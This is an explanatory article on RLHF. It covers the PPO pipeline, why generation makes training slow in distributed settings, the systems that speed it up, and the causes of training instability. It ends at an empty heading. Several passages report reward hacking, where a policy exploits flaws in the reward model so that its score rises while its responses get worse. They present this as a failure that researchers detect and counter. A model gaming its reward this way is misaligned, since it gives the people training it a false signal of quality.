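# Why RLHF is slow and unstable in distributed training, and the closed-form preference losses proposed in response

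## What is RLHF, and what was the complaint against it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare responses, a second network learns from their comparisons to score responses, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that score higher. Christiano and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI researchers began applying it to language models in 2019. It became widely known at the end of 2022, when OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT.

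RLHF fills a gap left by ordinary language-model training, which teaches a model only to continue text from the web. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with "George W. Bush" and then rambles on about plant breeders' rights and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

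From 2023, researchers complained that particular steps of RLHF made it slow and unstable. They proposed replacing its reinforcement learning (RL) with a loss (the quantity that training reduces) computed directly from stored pairs of better and worse responses.

### The three stages

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. Paid labelers wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to predict those responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A frozen copy of the resulting model later serves as the reference model.

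The next stage trains the reward model. For each of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses. Any two responses in a ranking form a preference pair, one preferred and one dispreferred, so a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and the usual way to allow for such noise is the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each preference as a matter of probability:

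$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response, $y_l$ the dispreferred one, $r$ the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The reward model is a copy of the fine-tuned model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs. Because the formula depends only on the difference between rewards, adding 10 to every reward would change no probability. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own demonstrations averaged zero.

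In the RL stage the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, responds to 31,000 prompts that carry no human labels, and the reward model stands in for the labelers. The aim is to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

that is, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the move. It is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$, and it equals zero when the two models agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the price.

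The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what it trained on. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI summarization experiment and reported two runs that went beyond that range. The KL divergence in these runs, both of their smallest model (one billion parameters), climbed to about 50 and 85. Both runs did well on the formal objective, which includes the penalty. But GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy ran whole sentences together without spaces.

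### Why the policy has to write during training

Neural networks normally learn by gradient descent, which computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires an unbroken chain of derivatives from the loss back to the weights. In RLHF the chain breaks at the text, because the reward model reads discrete tokens. A slight change in the weights may raise the probability of a word from 0.30 to 0.31, but the word produced either stays the same or becomes a different one, with no gradual change to differentiate. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) and *SuperHF* (2023), which proposed a supervised substitute for RL, both give this as the reason the objective is hard to optimize in the ordinary way.

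The *expected* reward does change smoothly with the weights, because it is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability. Nobody can compute that sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{249}$ strings of 53 tokens, the length that Huang and colleagues allowed for a summary. RL gets round the difficulty with an identity:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

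The right-hand side contains no derivative of the reward $R$, so a program can estimate it by sampling responses, scoring them, and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its score. But the average is over responses from the *current* policy. Each update makes the existing samples slightly out of date, and the policy soon has to generate new ones, so text generation has to be part of the training loop.

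### One iteration of PPO

Early RLHF nearly always used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits how much each update can gain from changing the policy. Huang and colleagues published settings that illustrate one iteration.

The policy first generates a summary of each of 512 Reddit posts. It produces each summary one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. A response sampled this way is called a rollout.

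Three other models then process the finished summaries. The reward model scores each summary at its end token, and a summary without an end token gets −1. The reference model computes its own probability for every token. The program then subtracts a KL penalty from the reward at each token, equal to $\beta$ (here 0.05) times the difference between the policy's log-probability and the reference model's. The value model, or critic, predicts the remaining reward at each token. A token gets a positive advantage if the outcome is better than predicted and a negative one if it is worse.

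Now the policy updates. For each token the program computes the importance ratio $\rho$, the probability that the current policy gives the token divided by the probability under the policy that sampled it. With $A$ for the advantage and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, PPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Suppose the policy generated a token with probability 0.10, and the token had a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective up to 0.12, but not beyond that. The value model trains at the same time to predict the rewards better. After four passes over the 512 summaries, the program discards them and the policy summarizes new posts. A full run of a million summaries takes about 1,950 such iterations.

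All four models are language models or close copies of one, and together they take up a lot of memory. Even on a machine with eight H100 graphics processors (GPUs), Huang and colleagues had to move the reference and reward models for their 6.9-billion-parameter model into the ordinary processor's memory. With larger models, developers have to spread the work over many GPUs and often many machines, which is called distributed training.

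### Online and offline, on-policy and off-policy

Online training samples new responses as it runs, while offline training uses a fixed dataset. Separately, responses are called on-policy if the current policy produced them and off-policy if an older version or a different model did.

PPO is an online algorithm, and its data start out on-policy. By the second pass over a batch, the policy has changed, so the summaries are slightly off-policy, and the importance ratio measures by how much. Training on stored comparisons between another model's responses is both offline and off-policy. An online system can also learn from off-policy data if its generators lag behind the latest weights. RLHF also has an offline component, because its reward model learns from a fixed set of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised models and some from policies trained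 with PPO.

### The complaint

In *KTO*, a paper that proposed a loss for responses labeled only as good or bad, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote that RLHF is often slow, mainly because the model has to generate samples, and "quite unstable in practice (especially in a distributed setting)". They said researchers had responded by designing closed-form losses that maximize the margin between preferred and dispreferred responses. Closed-form here means that a program can compute the loss exactly from stored responses and the models' probabilities, without sampling during training. The paper's main example was direct preference optimization (DPO), which under certain conditions has the same optimal policy as RLHF.

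The sentence about slowness and instability has no citation or measurement. Ethayarajh and colleagues relied on it again later in the paper, when they built a simplified PPO for comparison. They trained it only on offline data, to compare it fairly with offline methods, and used rewards of +1 and −1 instead of learned ones for simplicity. They also kept the frozen reference model as the denominator of the importance ratio and clipped less tightly, because RLHF is unstable in a distributed setting. This version performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest, Llama-30B. It was still unstable and sensitive to its settings, though less so than ordinary RLHF. Since it sampled nothing during training, this suggests that sampling is not the only cause of the instability.

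Other papers repeated the claim. *ALMol* (Gkoumas, 2024), a paper on translating between molecules and text, described RLHF as slow and unstable "especially in distributed settings" and this time cited a source, *Balancing Enhancement, Harmlessness, and General Capabilities* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Zheng and colleagues, at ByteDance, trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO on 16 A100 GPUs and reported instability, but they tied it to response length. The reward score sometimes rose in a way they called "unhealthy" as the policy drifted toward very long outputs, and favoring shorter responses steadied the training. They did not compare a distributed run with one on a single machine, so the reference supports the claim that RLHF is unstable but not the claim that the problem is worse in distributed settings.

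The rest of the complaint is older than the KTO paper and better supported. Two groups made it in May 2023 when introducing replacements for RLHF, though neither paper's introduction mentions distributed training. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), at Google, objected that PPO adds value and reward networks that may each be as large as the policy, which reduces the size of the largest model that can be trained in a given amount of memory. They added that rollouts in the loop make each optimization step much slower, and that tuning the process takes "niche expertise". They compared their model's summaries with ones OpenAI had already generated instead of implementing PPO themselves, because they considered getting PPO right a non-trivial task. Rafailov and colleagues, at Stanford, called RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and pointed to the computation needed to train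 several language models and sample from the policy in the loop.

### Four claims to test

The sentence in the KTO paper combines several claims that could be true or false independently. The claim that RLHF is slow is the easiest to check. Anyone with a working system can time an iteration, measure the share spent on generation, and then ask whether that share is inherent in the method or due to poor software.

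The evidence suggests that RLHF is fragile and that much of the fragility has to do with tuning. In an early count from *SuperHF*, the loss exploded in 37% of 100 RLHF runs with varied hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate), and the reward rose in only 15%. The sweep included bad settings on purpose, so it is better evidence of how narrow the workable range is than of how often a careful developer fails. Huang and colleagues used one learning rate for every stage and model size, repeated their training with four random seeds, and got policies that improved with scale, apart from the runaway billion-parameter runs. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also attributes the instability to sensitivity to hyperparameters and details of the code, citing research from 2019 and 2020.

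The added effect of distribution is harder to isolate. A clean test would run the same training on one machine and on many, with everything else equal, and measure speed and stability separately. *RLHFless* (2026) reports that adding more copies of the policy to generate text makes it slow and resource-intensive to keep their weights synchronized. This shows that distribution can slow training, but not that it makes training diverge, which is the problem the KTO paper mentions in its parenthesis.

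Training on stored preference pairs avoids the time and computation that sampling requires, because it uses no new samples. It also gives up feedback on the policy's current responses, so whether the resulting model is as good has to be tested. Lambert, who helped popularize DPO, writes in the November 2026 edition of his book that RL-based methods "continue to win out" despite the simplicity of the alternatives.

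## Why is RLHF slow?

RLHF is slow mainly because a language model produces text one token at a time. Generating responses needs only a small part of the arithmetic in an RLHF iteration but usually takes more than half the time. Developers who spread PPO's four models over many GPUs also lose time to idle hardware and copying weights.

### Why writing takes longer than learning

A GPU has to read all of a model's weights from memory to produce each token. A model with 7 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 14 GB of weights. An A100, a common data-center GPU when the complaints about RLHF began, reads about 2 TB per second, so one token takes at least 7 milliseconds. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the GPU has to generate them one at a time, and a response of 256 tokens takes at least 1.8 seconds.

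Very little of that time goes to arithmetic. The model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, or about 3.6 trillion for the whole response. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion per second. Once the response exists, the model can compute the probabilities of all 256 tokens in parallel, reading the weights only once, in a forward pass that takes about 12 milliseconds. Learning also requires a backward pass, which takes about twice as long, for a total of about 35 milliseconds. Under these ideal conditions, generating the response takes about fifty times as long as learning from it.

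*DeepSpeed-Chat* (Yao, Aminabadi et al., 2023) described the same imbalance in Microsoft's open-source RLHF system. With prompts and responses of 256 tokens each, generation accounted for about 20% of the computation in the RL stage. This matches a rough count in which generation needs as much arithmetic as one forward pass over the text, the reference model needs another, and updating the policy needs three. Generation could still take a large part of the time, because the policy had to run 256 times in a row and memory speed limited each run.

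Yao and colleagues also timed the full RLHF pipeline for a 13-billion-parameter model on one machine with eight A100s. Supervised fine-tuning took 2.5 hours, and training the reward model, which had only 350 million parameters, took 15 minutes. The RL stage took 10.8 of the 13.6 hours.

### Batches and stragglers

A GPU can generate many responses at once because it can apply each weight it reads to every response in the batch. In the example above, each extra response adds about 0.045 milliseconds of arithmetic per step, on top of the 7 milliseconds needed to read the weights. About 150 responses could share a step before the arithmetic took longer than the reading.

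Memory usually limits the batch size further. To avoid reprocessing the whole text at every step, the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the KV cache. For Llama 2 7B, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token. With 128 prompts of 256 tokens each and responses of the same length, it grows to 34 GB, and the GPU has to read it along with the weights at every step. The batch takes about 5 seconds to generate, less than three times as long as a single response, but produces 128 times as much text.

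Measurements show a similar effect. In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a machine with eight A40 GPUs, with each copy of the model split across two GPUs. One step took 15.4 milliseconds for a single response and 24.4 milliseconds for 128 responses.

Much of this gain disappears when responses differ in length. Standard RLHF is synchronous, meaning that the update starts only after every response in the batch is complete. Suppose 127 of the 128 responses end after 256 tokens and the last, called a straggler, continues to 1,024. The straggler needs 768 more steps of at least 7 milliseconds each, or 5.4 seconds in total, which is longer than the whole batch had taken until then. During that time the GPU produces only one token per step.

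Stragglers are common. *RLHFSpec* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. In one of the paper's own runs, a copy of the model with 24 unfinished responses was producing 1,453 tokens per second, while another copy with one response left was producing 103.

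Response lengths vary much more on math problems. When Zhao, Wang and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer them, about 2% of responses exceeded 16,000 tokens, or nearly three in every batch of 128. Depending on the maximum length, the system spent between 46% and 82% of its generation time with only one response unfinished. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, each GPU performed 13.7 trillion operations per second while most responses were still running and 0.11 trillion near the end.

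### How much of the time goes to generation

*OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that generation took 80% of the training time for PPO with Llama 2 7B on A100s. Wang and colleagues found that it took more than 68.4% with Llama 3.1 8B. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives timings for Nvidia's RLHF software on up to 1,008 H100 GPUs. The table below compares these figures with others from the same papers. Where a paper gives seconds for each stage, the share is calculated from those times.

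| Policy | Hardware and software | Share of time spent on generation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | A100s, initial profile | 80% | Hu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 A800s, DeepSpeed-Chat | 69% | Hu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 16 A800s, OpenRLHF | 56% | Hu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 A800s, DeepSpeed-Chat | 33% | Hu and colleagues |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 A800s, OpenRLHF | 50% | Hu and colleagues |
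| Llama 3 70B | 96 H100s, NeMo-Aligner | 67% | Shen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1,008 H100s, NeMo-Aligner | 85% | Shen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 A40s, math problems | 64–82% | Zhao, Wang and colleagues |

Differences in software explain part of the spread. For the same 1,024 prompts, DeepSpeed-Chat took 590 seconds to generate the 7B model's responses, while OpenRLHF took 263. A system can spend a small share of its time on generation and still generate slowly. At 70B, DeepSpeed-Chat spent only a third of its time generating responses, but this took 3,473 seconds, compared with 2,253 for OpenRLHF. Generation took a smaller share of the time because scoring, training and moving the weights had slowed down even more.

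Response length matters too. In the runs of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, the share rose with the maximum length. Shen and colleagues' 405B model wrote an average of 916 tokens in its first few steps, compared with 351 for their 70B model. The 405B model was also too large to run generation on one machine, so its layers had to pass results between machines for every token. Generation took 140 of the 165 seconds in each iteration, while training took less than 6.

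A larger reward or value model also reduces the share, because it lengthens the rest of the iteration. DeepSpeed-Chat's reward model was tiny compared with its policy, while Shen and colleagues used a value model as large as the policy.

The maximum speedup from faster generation depends on how much of each iteration generation takes. Eliminating generation entirely would make an iteration five times as fast if generation takes 80% of the time, but only twice as fast if it takes 50%.

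Newer GPUs have not removed the imbalance. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPU utilization across the stages of PPO on an A40, an A100 and the newer H200. On all three, utilization was below 40% during generation and higher during scoring and training.

The highest shares come from training models to reason at length, which often uses an automatic check of the answer instead of a reward model fitted to human preferences. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured about 85% in *Taming the Long-Tail* and noted that reasoning responses are often more than ten times as long as those in typical RLHF. They also published a ByteDance log showing that 128 GPUs took 11 days to complete 385 steps with a 32-billion-parameter model. In *APRIL*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) cite the OpenRLHF team's figure of over 90%. The training loop is of the same kind, but these shares are too high for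 an ordinary chat model with answers of a few hundred tokens.

### What more GPUs cost

Memory is the first reason to use several GPUs. With Adam, the usual optimizer, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a higher-precision copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. A frozen parameter takes only 2. If all four models have 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value model need 112 GB each, and the reward and reference models need 14 GB each. The total is 252 GB, before the KV cache and the activations (intermediate results that the backward pass needs), while supervised fine-tuning of the same policy needs only 112 GB. At 70 billion parameters the total is 2,520 GB, which requires at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB each.

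Developers can reduce this total by using small reward models, as Yao and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues kept the reference model's weights in CPU memory and swapped them with the policy's when needed. They did the same with the reward and value models. Swapping saves GPU memory but takes time.

Developers then have to decide how to spread each model across GPUs. In data parallelism, every GPU or group of GPUs holds a complete copy of the model and processes different texts. Tensor parallelism divides each layer among several GPUs, which must exchange results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers.

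The best way to split a model across GPUs for training is usually a poor one for generation. Training has to store gradients and optimizer data and involves a lot of arithmetic that GPUs can share, so it often requires splitting the model into many pieces. Generation needs less memory and usually runs faster with fewer pieces and more copies of the model. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HybridFlow* on 16 GPUs, using a 7B model split into eight pieces for training. Generation took 60.3% less time with two pieces per copy than with eight. Using one piece brought no further gain because each GPU then had to hold a larger KV cache.

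When training and generation divide the weights across GPUs differently, the system must rearrange or copy the weights in every iteration, because each update changes them. A 70B model has 140 GB of weights. Sheng and colleagues reported that the transfer took up to 36.4% of an iteration in OpenRLHF, which kept one copy of the policy for training and another, on different GPUs, for generation.

In Hu and colleagues' own timings, the same step took 112 seconds, only 2.5% of an iteration for a 70B model. The time savings Sheng and colleagues reported imply that OpenRLHF took a similar time in their tests, about 88 seconds. The step's share of the iteration differed mainly because the other stages differed in length. As those stages get faster, a fixed transfer time takes up a larger share.

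Idle GPUs also slow RLHF. If each model has its own GPUs, those holding the reward, reference and value models sit idle while the policy generates. In a simple example from Sheng and colleagues, separate GPUs for the policy and the value model are idle for a third of the time. Putting all the models on the same GPUs avoids this, but the models must then run in turn and share the memory, which leaves less room for the KV cache.

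In Sheng and colleagues' tests, having the models share GPUs worked best on 16 to 64 GPUs, while placing them on separate GPUs was sometimes faster on larger clusters. With 13B models and 128 GPUs, the fastest arrangement gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the value model and 16 each to the reward and reference models.

Parallel generation can also duplicate work, because GPUs writing responses to the same prompt may each have to process that prompt. In a test with a three-billion-parameter model and four responses per prompt, *RLHFless* attributes about 22% of GPU time to this repetition. Its system processes each prompt once and rents GPUs only while they have work, which made training up to 1.35 times as fast and cut the cost by up to 44.8%.

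Adding GPUs can still make RLHF faster overall. Yao and colleagues' RL stage for a 13B model took 9 hours on eight 80-GB A100s and 1.25 hours on 64, while the price rose only from $290 to $320. Shen and colleagues went from 24 machines to 96 and shortened an iteration from 190 seconds to 57, a speedup of 3.35 with four times the hardware.

Both groups attribute the lost efficiency partly to the fixed batch size. With more GPUs, each GPU gets fewer responses, and small batches use the hardware poorly. The complaint about distributed settings is therefore justified on efficiency, but distributing the work still shortens the run.

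### What engineering has won back

Much of the early slowness came from poor software. DeepSpeed-Chat was up to 19 times as fast as the systems Yao and colleagues compared it with, and they concluded that those systems had run at less than 5% of their potential. The main improvement was to generate text with an inference engine, which is code designed for running models rather than training them. An inference engine manages the KV cache carefully and reads memory at close to full speed.

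Later systems went further by adopting separate generation engines, such as vLLM in OpenRLHF. In the 7B benchmark above, OpenRLHF generated on only four of its 16 GPUs and still finished generating in less than half the time DeepSpeed-Chat needed on all 16, so each GPU generated output about nine times as fast. When Shen and colleagues removed Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM engine from their system, an iteration with the 70B model took 372 seconds instead of 54.

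HybridFlow, which ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong developed and released as verl, made switching between training and generation faster. Suppose a 7B model is split into eight pieces for training and two for generation. Each GPU holds 1.75 GB of weights during training and needs 7 GB for generation. HybridFlow assigns the generation pieces so that each GPU's training piece is part of its generation piece, and the GPU fetches only the missing 5.25 GB. DeepSpeed-Chat would gather the entire 14 GB on every GPU before dividing it again. On 70B models, HybridFlow cut the switching time by up to 89.1%.

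Sheng and colleagues reported that their system had between 1.53 and 20.57 times the throughput of earlier systems. The top figure comes from a comparison with a version of NeMo-Aligner that generated without a KV cache, so it mostly reflects the lack of a feature that any inference engine supplies. With PPO, their system averaged 3.67 times the throughput of DeepSpeed-Chat and 3.25 times that of OpenRLHF, the other two systems tested. They also forced all responses to 1,024 tokens because some of the older systems handled uneven lengths poorly. This made the comparison fairer but removed stragglers.

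Stage fusion deals with stragglers by starting the next stage before the last response is complete. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach and credits one system, RLHFuse, with up to 3.7 times the throughput of earlier systems. RLHFuse scores finished responses while longer ones are still being generated, and interleaves policy and value model updates so that each fills gaps in the other's schedule.

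OPPO starts scoring even sooner, sending each response to the reward model in chunks while the policy is still generating it. It also begins a few more responses than it needs and carries the unfinished ones over to the next iteration. Yan and colleagues measured speedups of 1.8 to 2.8 times with no loss in final reward, though only against TRL, a popular library from Hugging Face. One drawback of overlapping stages is that models running at the same time compete for the same memory and processors.

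APRIL relies only on carrying over unfinished responses. It requests 512 responses, stops when 256 are complete and resumes the rest in the next step. This raised throughput by 22.5% on average, but about 40% of the tokens in a typical later step came from an earlier version of the policy, so the data were no longer fully on-policy. Asynchronous training, which runs generation and learning at the same time, goes much further in accepting off-policy data for higher throughput.

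Other methods speed up the stragglers without changing the training data. Wang and colleagues move unfinished responses from busy GPUs to nearly idle ones. For the two model copies above, moving five responses from the first to the second raised their combined output from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues change how many GPUs the model is split across partway through generation. With one response left, splitting the model over eight GPUs instead of two cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 milliseconds. With 128 responses, the same change raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 milliseconds, because the GPUs spent more time exchanging results. Their system therefore starts with small groups of GPUs and switches to larger ones when it predicts that doing so will save more time than the switch takes. This shortened iterations by up to 27.2%.

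Speculative decoding lets the policy generate more than one token per forward pass. A small draft model proposes the next several tokens, and the policy checks them all in a single pass. With a small batch, this takes little longer than generating one token, because the GPU has to read the same weights either way. The policy keeps the proposed tokens before the first one it rejects. The rejection rule guarantees that the text has exactly the same probability distribution as text sampled from the policy in the ordinary way, so the data stay on-policy.

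In RLHF, the draft model falls behind because the policy keeps changing. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the policy accepts fewer of the draft model's guesses early in training and after large updates. With large batches, checking the guesses also takes longer, because the GPU no longer has spare compute.

Wang and colleagues adjust the number of guesses in speculative decoding as the batch shrinks. Speculative decoding alone made generation 1.18 times as fast, the adjustment raised this to 1.95, and moving responses between GPUs raised it to 2.32. Over all of training, their system was up to 1.5 times as fast as verl. Hu, Yang and colleagues retrain the draft model during generation on GPUs that have no responses left to generate, and report speedups of more than 1.7 times for reasoning models.

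Some systems don't use a draft model and take guesses from previous responses instead. *NgramRL* (2026) reuses the policy's recent answers to the same prompt and gains between 3.6 and 7.8 tokens per forward pass once it has enough of them. *BubbleSpec* (2026) points out that older answers don't help during the first pass through the prompts, which can last days or weeks in a large run. It instead drafts responses for the next step during the idle time caused by stragglers.

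*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a large scientific model, found that in full-scale training, speculative decoding made generation about twice as fast and the whole RL run 1.7 times as fast. These figures imply that generation took about 82% of the run's time before the change and about 70% after it.

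## Why can RLHF be unstable on any hardware?

RLHF can be unstable even on a single GPU. The policy learns from a noisy gradient, and the value model that PPO uses to reduce the noise makes errors too. The policy can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured fluctuations in PPO runs that all took place on one A100. Spreading the work over many machines can add numerical mismatches and stale data.

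### What goes wrong

Developers use "instability" to describe several different failures. In one, the reward rises while the responses get worse. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports this failure in a seven-billion-parameter Chinese chat model trained with ordinary PPO. The reward climbed and the training loss settled smoothly, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses correspondingly better. The policy had fallen into fixed patterns that scored well. Its responses had become longer and more predictable, and its KL divergence from the reference model had grown. The researchers therefore recommend monitoring these three measures, which reveal a collapse better than the reward or the loss.

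The KL divergence can also grow uncontrollably, as it did in two of the billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues described earlier. Those two differed from the other runs of that size only in the random seed. In other failures, the responses shrink until the policy can no longer do the task, or a single batch produces a gradient far larger than usual (a gradient spike) and one update undoes the progress made by many earlier ones.

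### Why the gradient is noisy

Written token by token, the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[A_1 g_1 + A_2 g_2 + \cdots + A_T g_T\big]$$

where $J$ is the objective, $T$ the number of tokens in the response, $g_t$ the gradient of the log-probability that the policy gives token $t$ after the prompt and the earlier tokens, and $A_t$ the weight on that token. In the simplest version, every $A_t$ equals the reward for the whole response. If a 300-token response contains one false claim but still scores well, the update makes all 300 tokens more likely, including the false claim. Such mistakes average out over many samples, because responses with false claims score lower on the whole, but this can take a great many samples.

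A small example shows how many samples this can take. Suppose a policy answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and the rewards are 10 for "yes" and 11 for "no". One parameter controls the choice, and raising it makes "yes" more likely. Suppose the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that parameter is 0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". A sampled "yes" then gives a gradient of 5, and a sampled "no" gives −5.5. The expected gradient is −0.25, which correctly makes "no" more likely, but each sample differs from it by 5.25. It takes 441 samples to reduce the standard error of the average to 0.25, the size of the expected gradient itself.

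Subtracting 10.5 from both rewards solves the problem, because both answers then give a gradient of −0.25. A number subtracted this way is called a baseline. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as it doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

Longer responses add noise. If each token contributes a similar amount, a 400-token response has about twice the noise of a 100-token one. Chen and colleagues argue that, with a poor baseline, the expected squared size of the gradient grows at least in proportion to length, so long responses have more influence on the update.

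### How the value model's errors reach the policy

PPO's baseline is $V_t$, the value model's prediction just before each token, and the advantage usually comes from generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

$r_t$ is any reward received at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the change in expected total reward after generating that token. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual remaining reward minus $V_t$. Errors in $V_t$ then add noise but don't bias the policy update. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is just $\delta_t$, which uses the next prediction in place of the actual later rewards. This is much less noisy, but errors in that prediction bias the update. Developers commonly set $\lambda$ to 0.95.

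The errors can reinforce one another. The value model learns to predict the rewards of the current policy, so when a wrong prediction changes the policy, it also changes what the value model has to predict. When the $\lambda$ used to train the value model is below 1, the training targets also include the model's earlier predictions.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one collapse to the common practice of initializing the value model from the reward model. The reward model is trained to score only complete responses, and its scores for partial ones are usually low. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the score was −4.87 at the first token and 0.65 at the last. When these scores are used as predictions of the final reward, the predicted reward tends to rise over the response. Each token's advantage includes the rises that come after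 it, so the earliest tokens get the largest positive advantages whether or not they helped. Yuan and colleagues attribute to this bias the shrinking responses they saw when training a 32-billion-parameter model on competition math.

Plain PPO solved 5.6% of the test problems. Training the value model on responses from a fixed policy before RL began stopped the shrinkage. A second change set $\lambda$ to 1 for the value model's targets while keeping it lower for the policy. With both changes, accuracy reached 41.9%.

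The second change matters more for long responses. At $\lambda = 0.95$, about 7% of the final reward reaches the first token of a 53-token summary directly, but almost none reaches the first token of a 1,000-token response. This may be why Zheng, Dou and colleagues, who trained on ordinary dialogue, found that the value model's starting point had little effect on the final result. Training the value model beforehand still steadied the early updates.

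### What clipping limits

Multiplying the advantage $A$ by the importance ratio $\rho$ corrects for how the policy has changed since sampling. If a token's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the token would appear 1.5 times as often in fresh data, so its advantage is multiplied by 1.5. PPO maximizes the smaller of $\rho A$ and its clipped version. The table shows the result for a token sampled with probability 0.10, again with $\varepsilon = 0.2$.

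| Advantage | New probability | $\rho A$ | Clipped term | Objective | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.11 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Raises the probability |
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| −1 | 0.05 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |
| −1 | 0.15 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |
| −1 | 0.50 | −5.0 | −1.2 | −5.0 | Lowers it, with five times the weight |

Clipping doesn't apply in the last row, where a token has a negative advantage but its probability has risen, so the weight grows with the ratio. A few such tokens can dominate a batch, which is one cause of gradient spikes.

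The correction also depends on accurate probabilities. Huang and colleagues had to turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights give a token a different probability each time, so the ratios differ from 1 even before the policy has changed.

Clipping may matter less in ordinary RLHF than its role in PPO suggests. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it either slightly improved the reward or made no difference. The data were nearly on-policy, so most probability ratios stayed close to 1.

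Clipping also limits only the change since the last batch, so a policy can still drift far from the reference model in many small steps. Zheng, Dou and colleagues tried several ways to restrain PPO, including rescaling and clipping the rewards. All of them helped for a while, but only a penalty on KL divergence or on low entropy (too little variety in the policy's choices) kept training stable for long. They preferred the KL penalty because the entropy term was very sensitive to its settings. Their final method, PPO-max, combined the KL penalty with normalized and clipped rewards, a pre-trained value model and a cap on gradient size. Training with it stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

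Lambert notes that many developers have dropped the KL penalty when training reasoning models. Yuan and colleagues did so because their reward came from an automatic answer check, which is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

### The DPO paper's diagnosis

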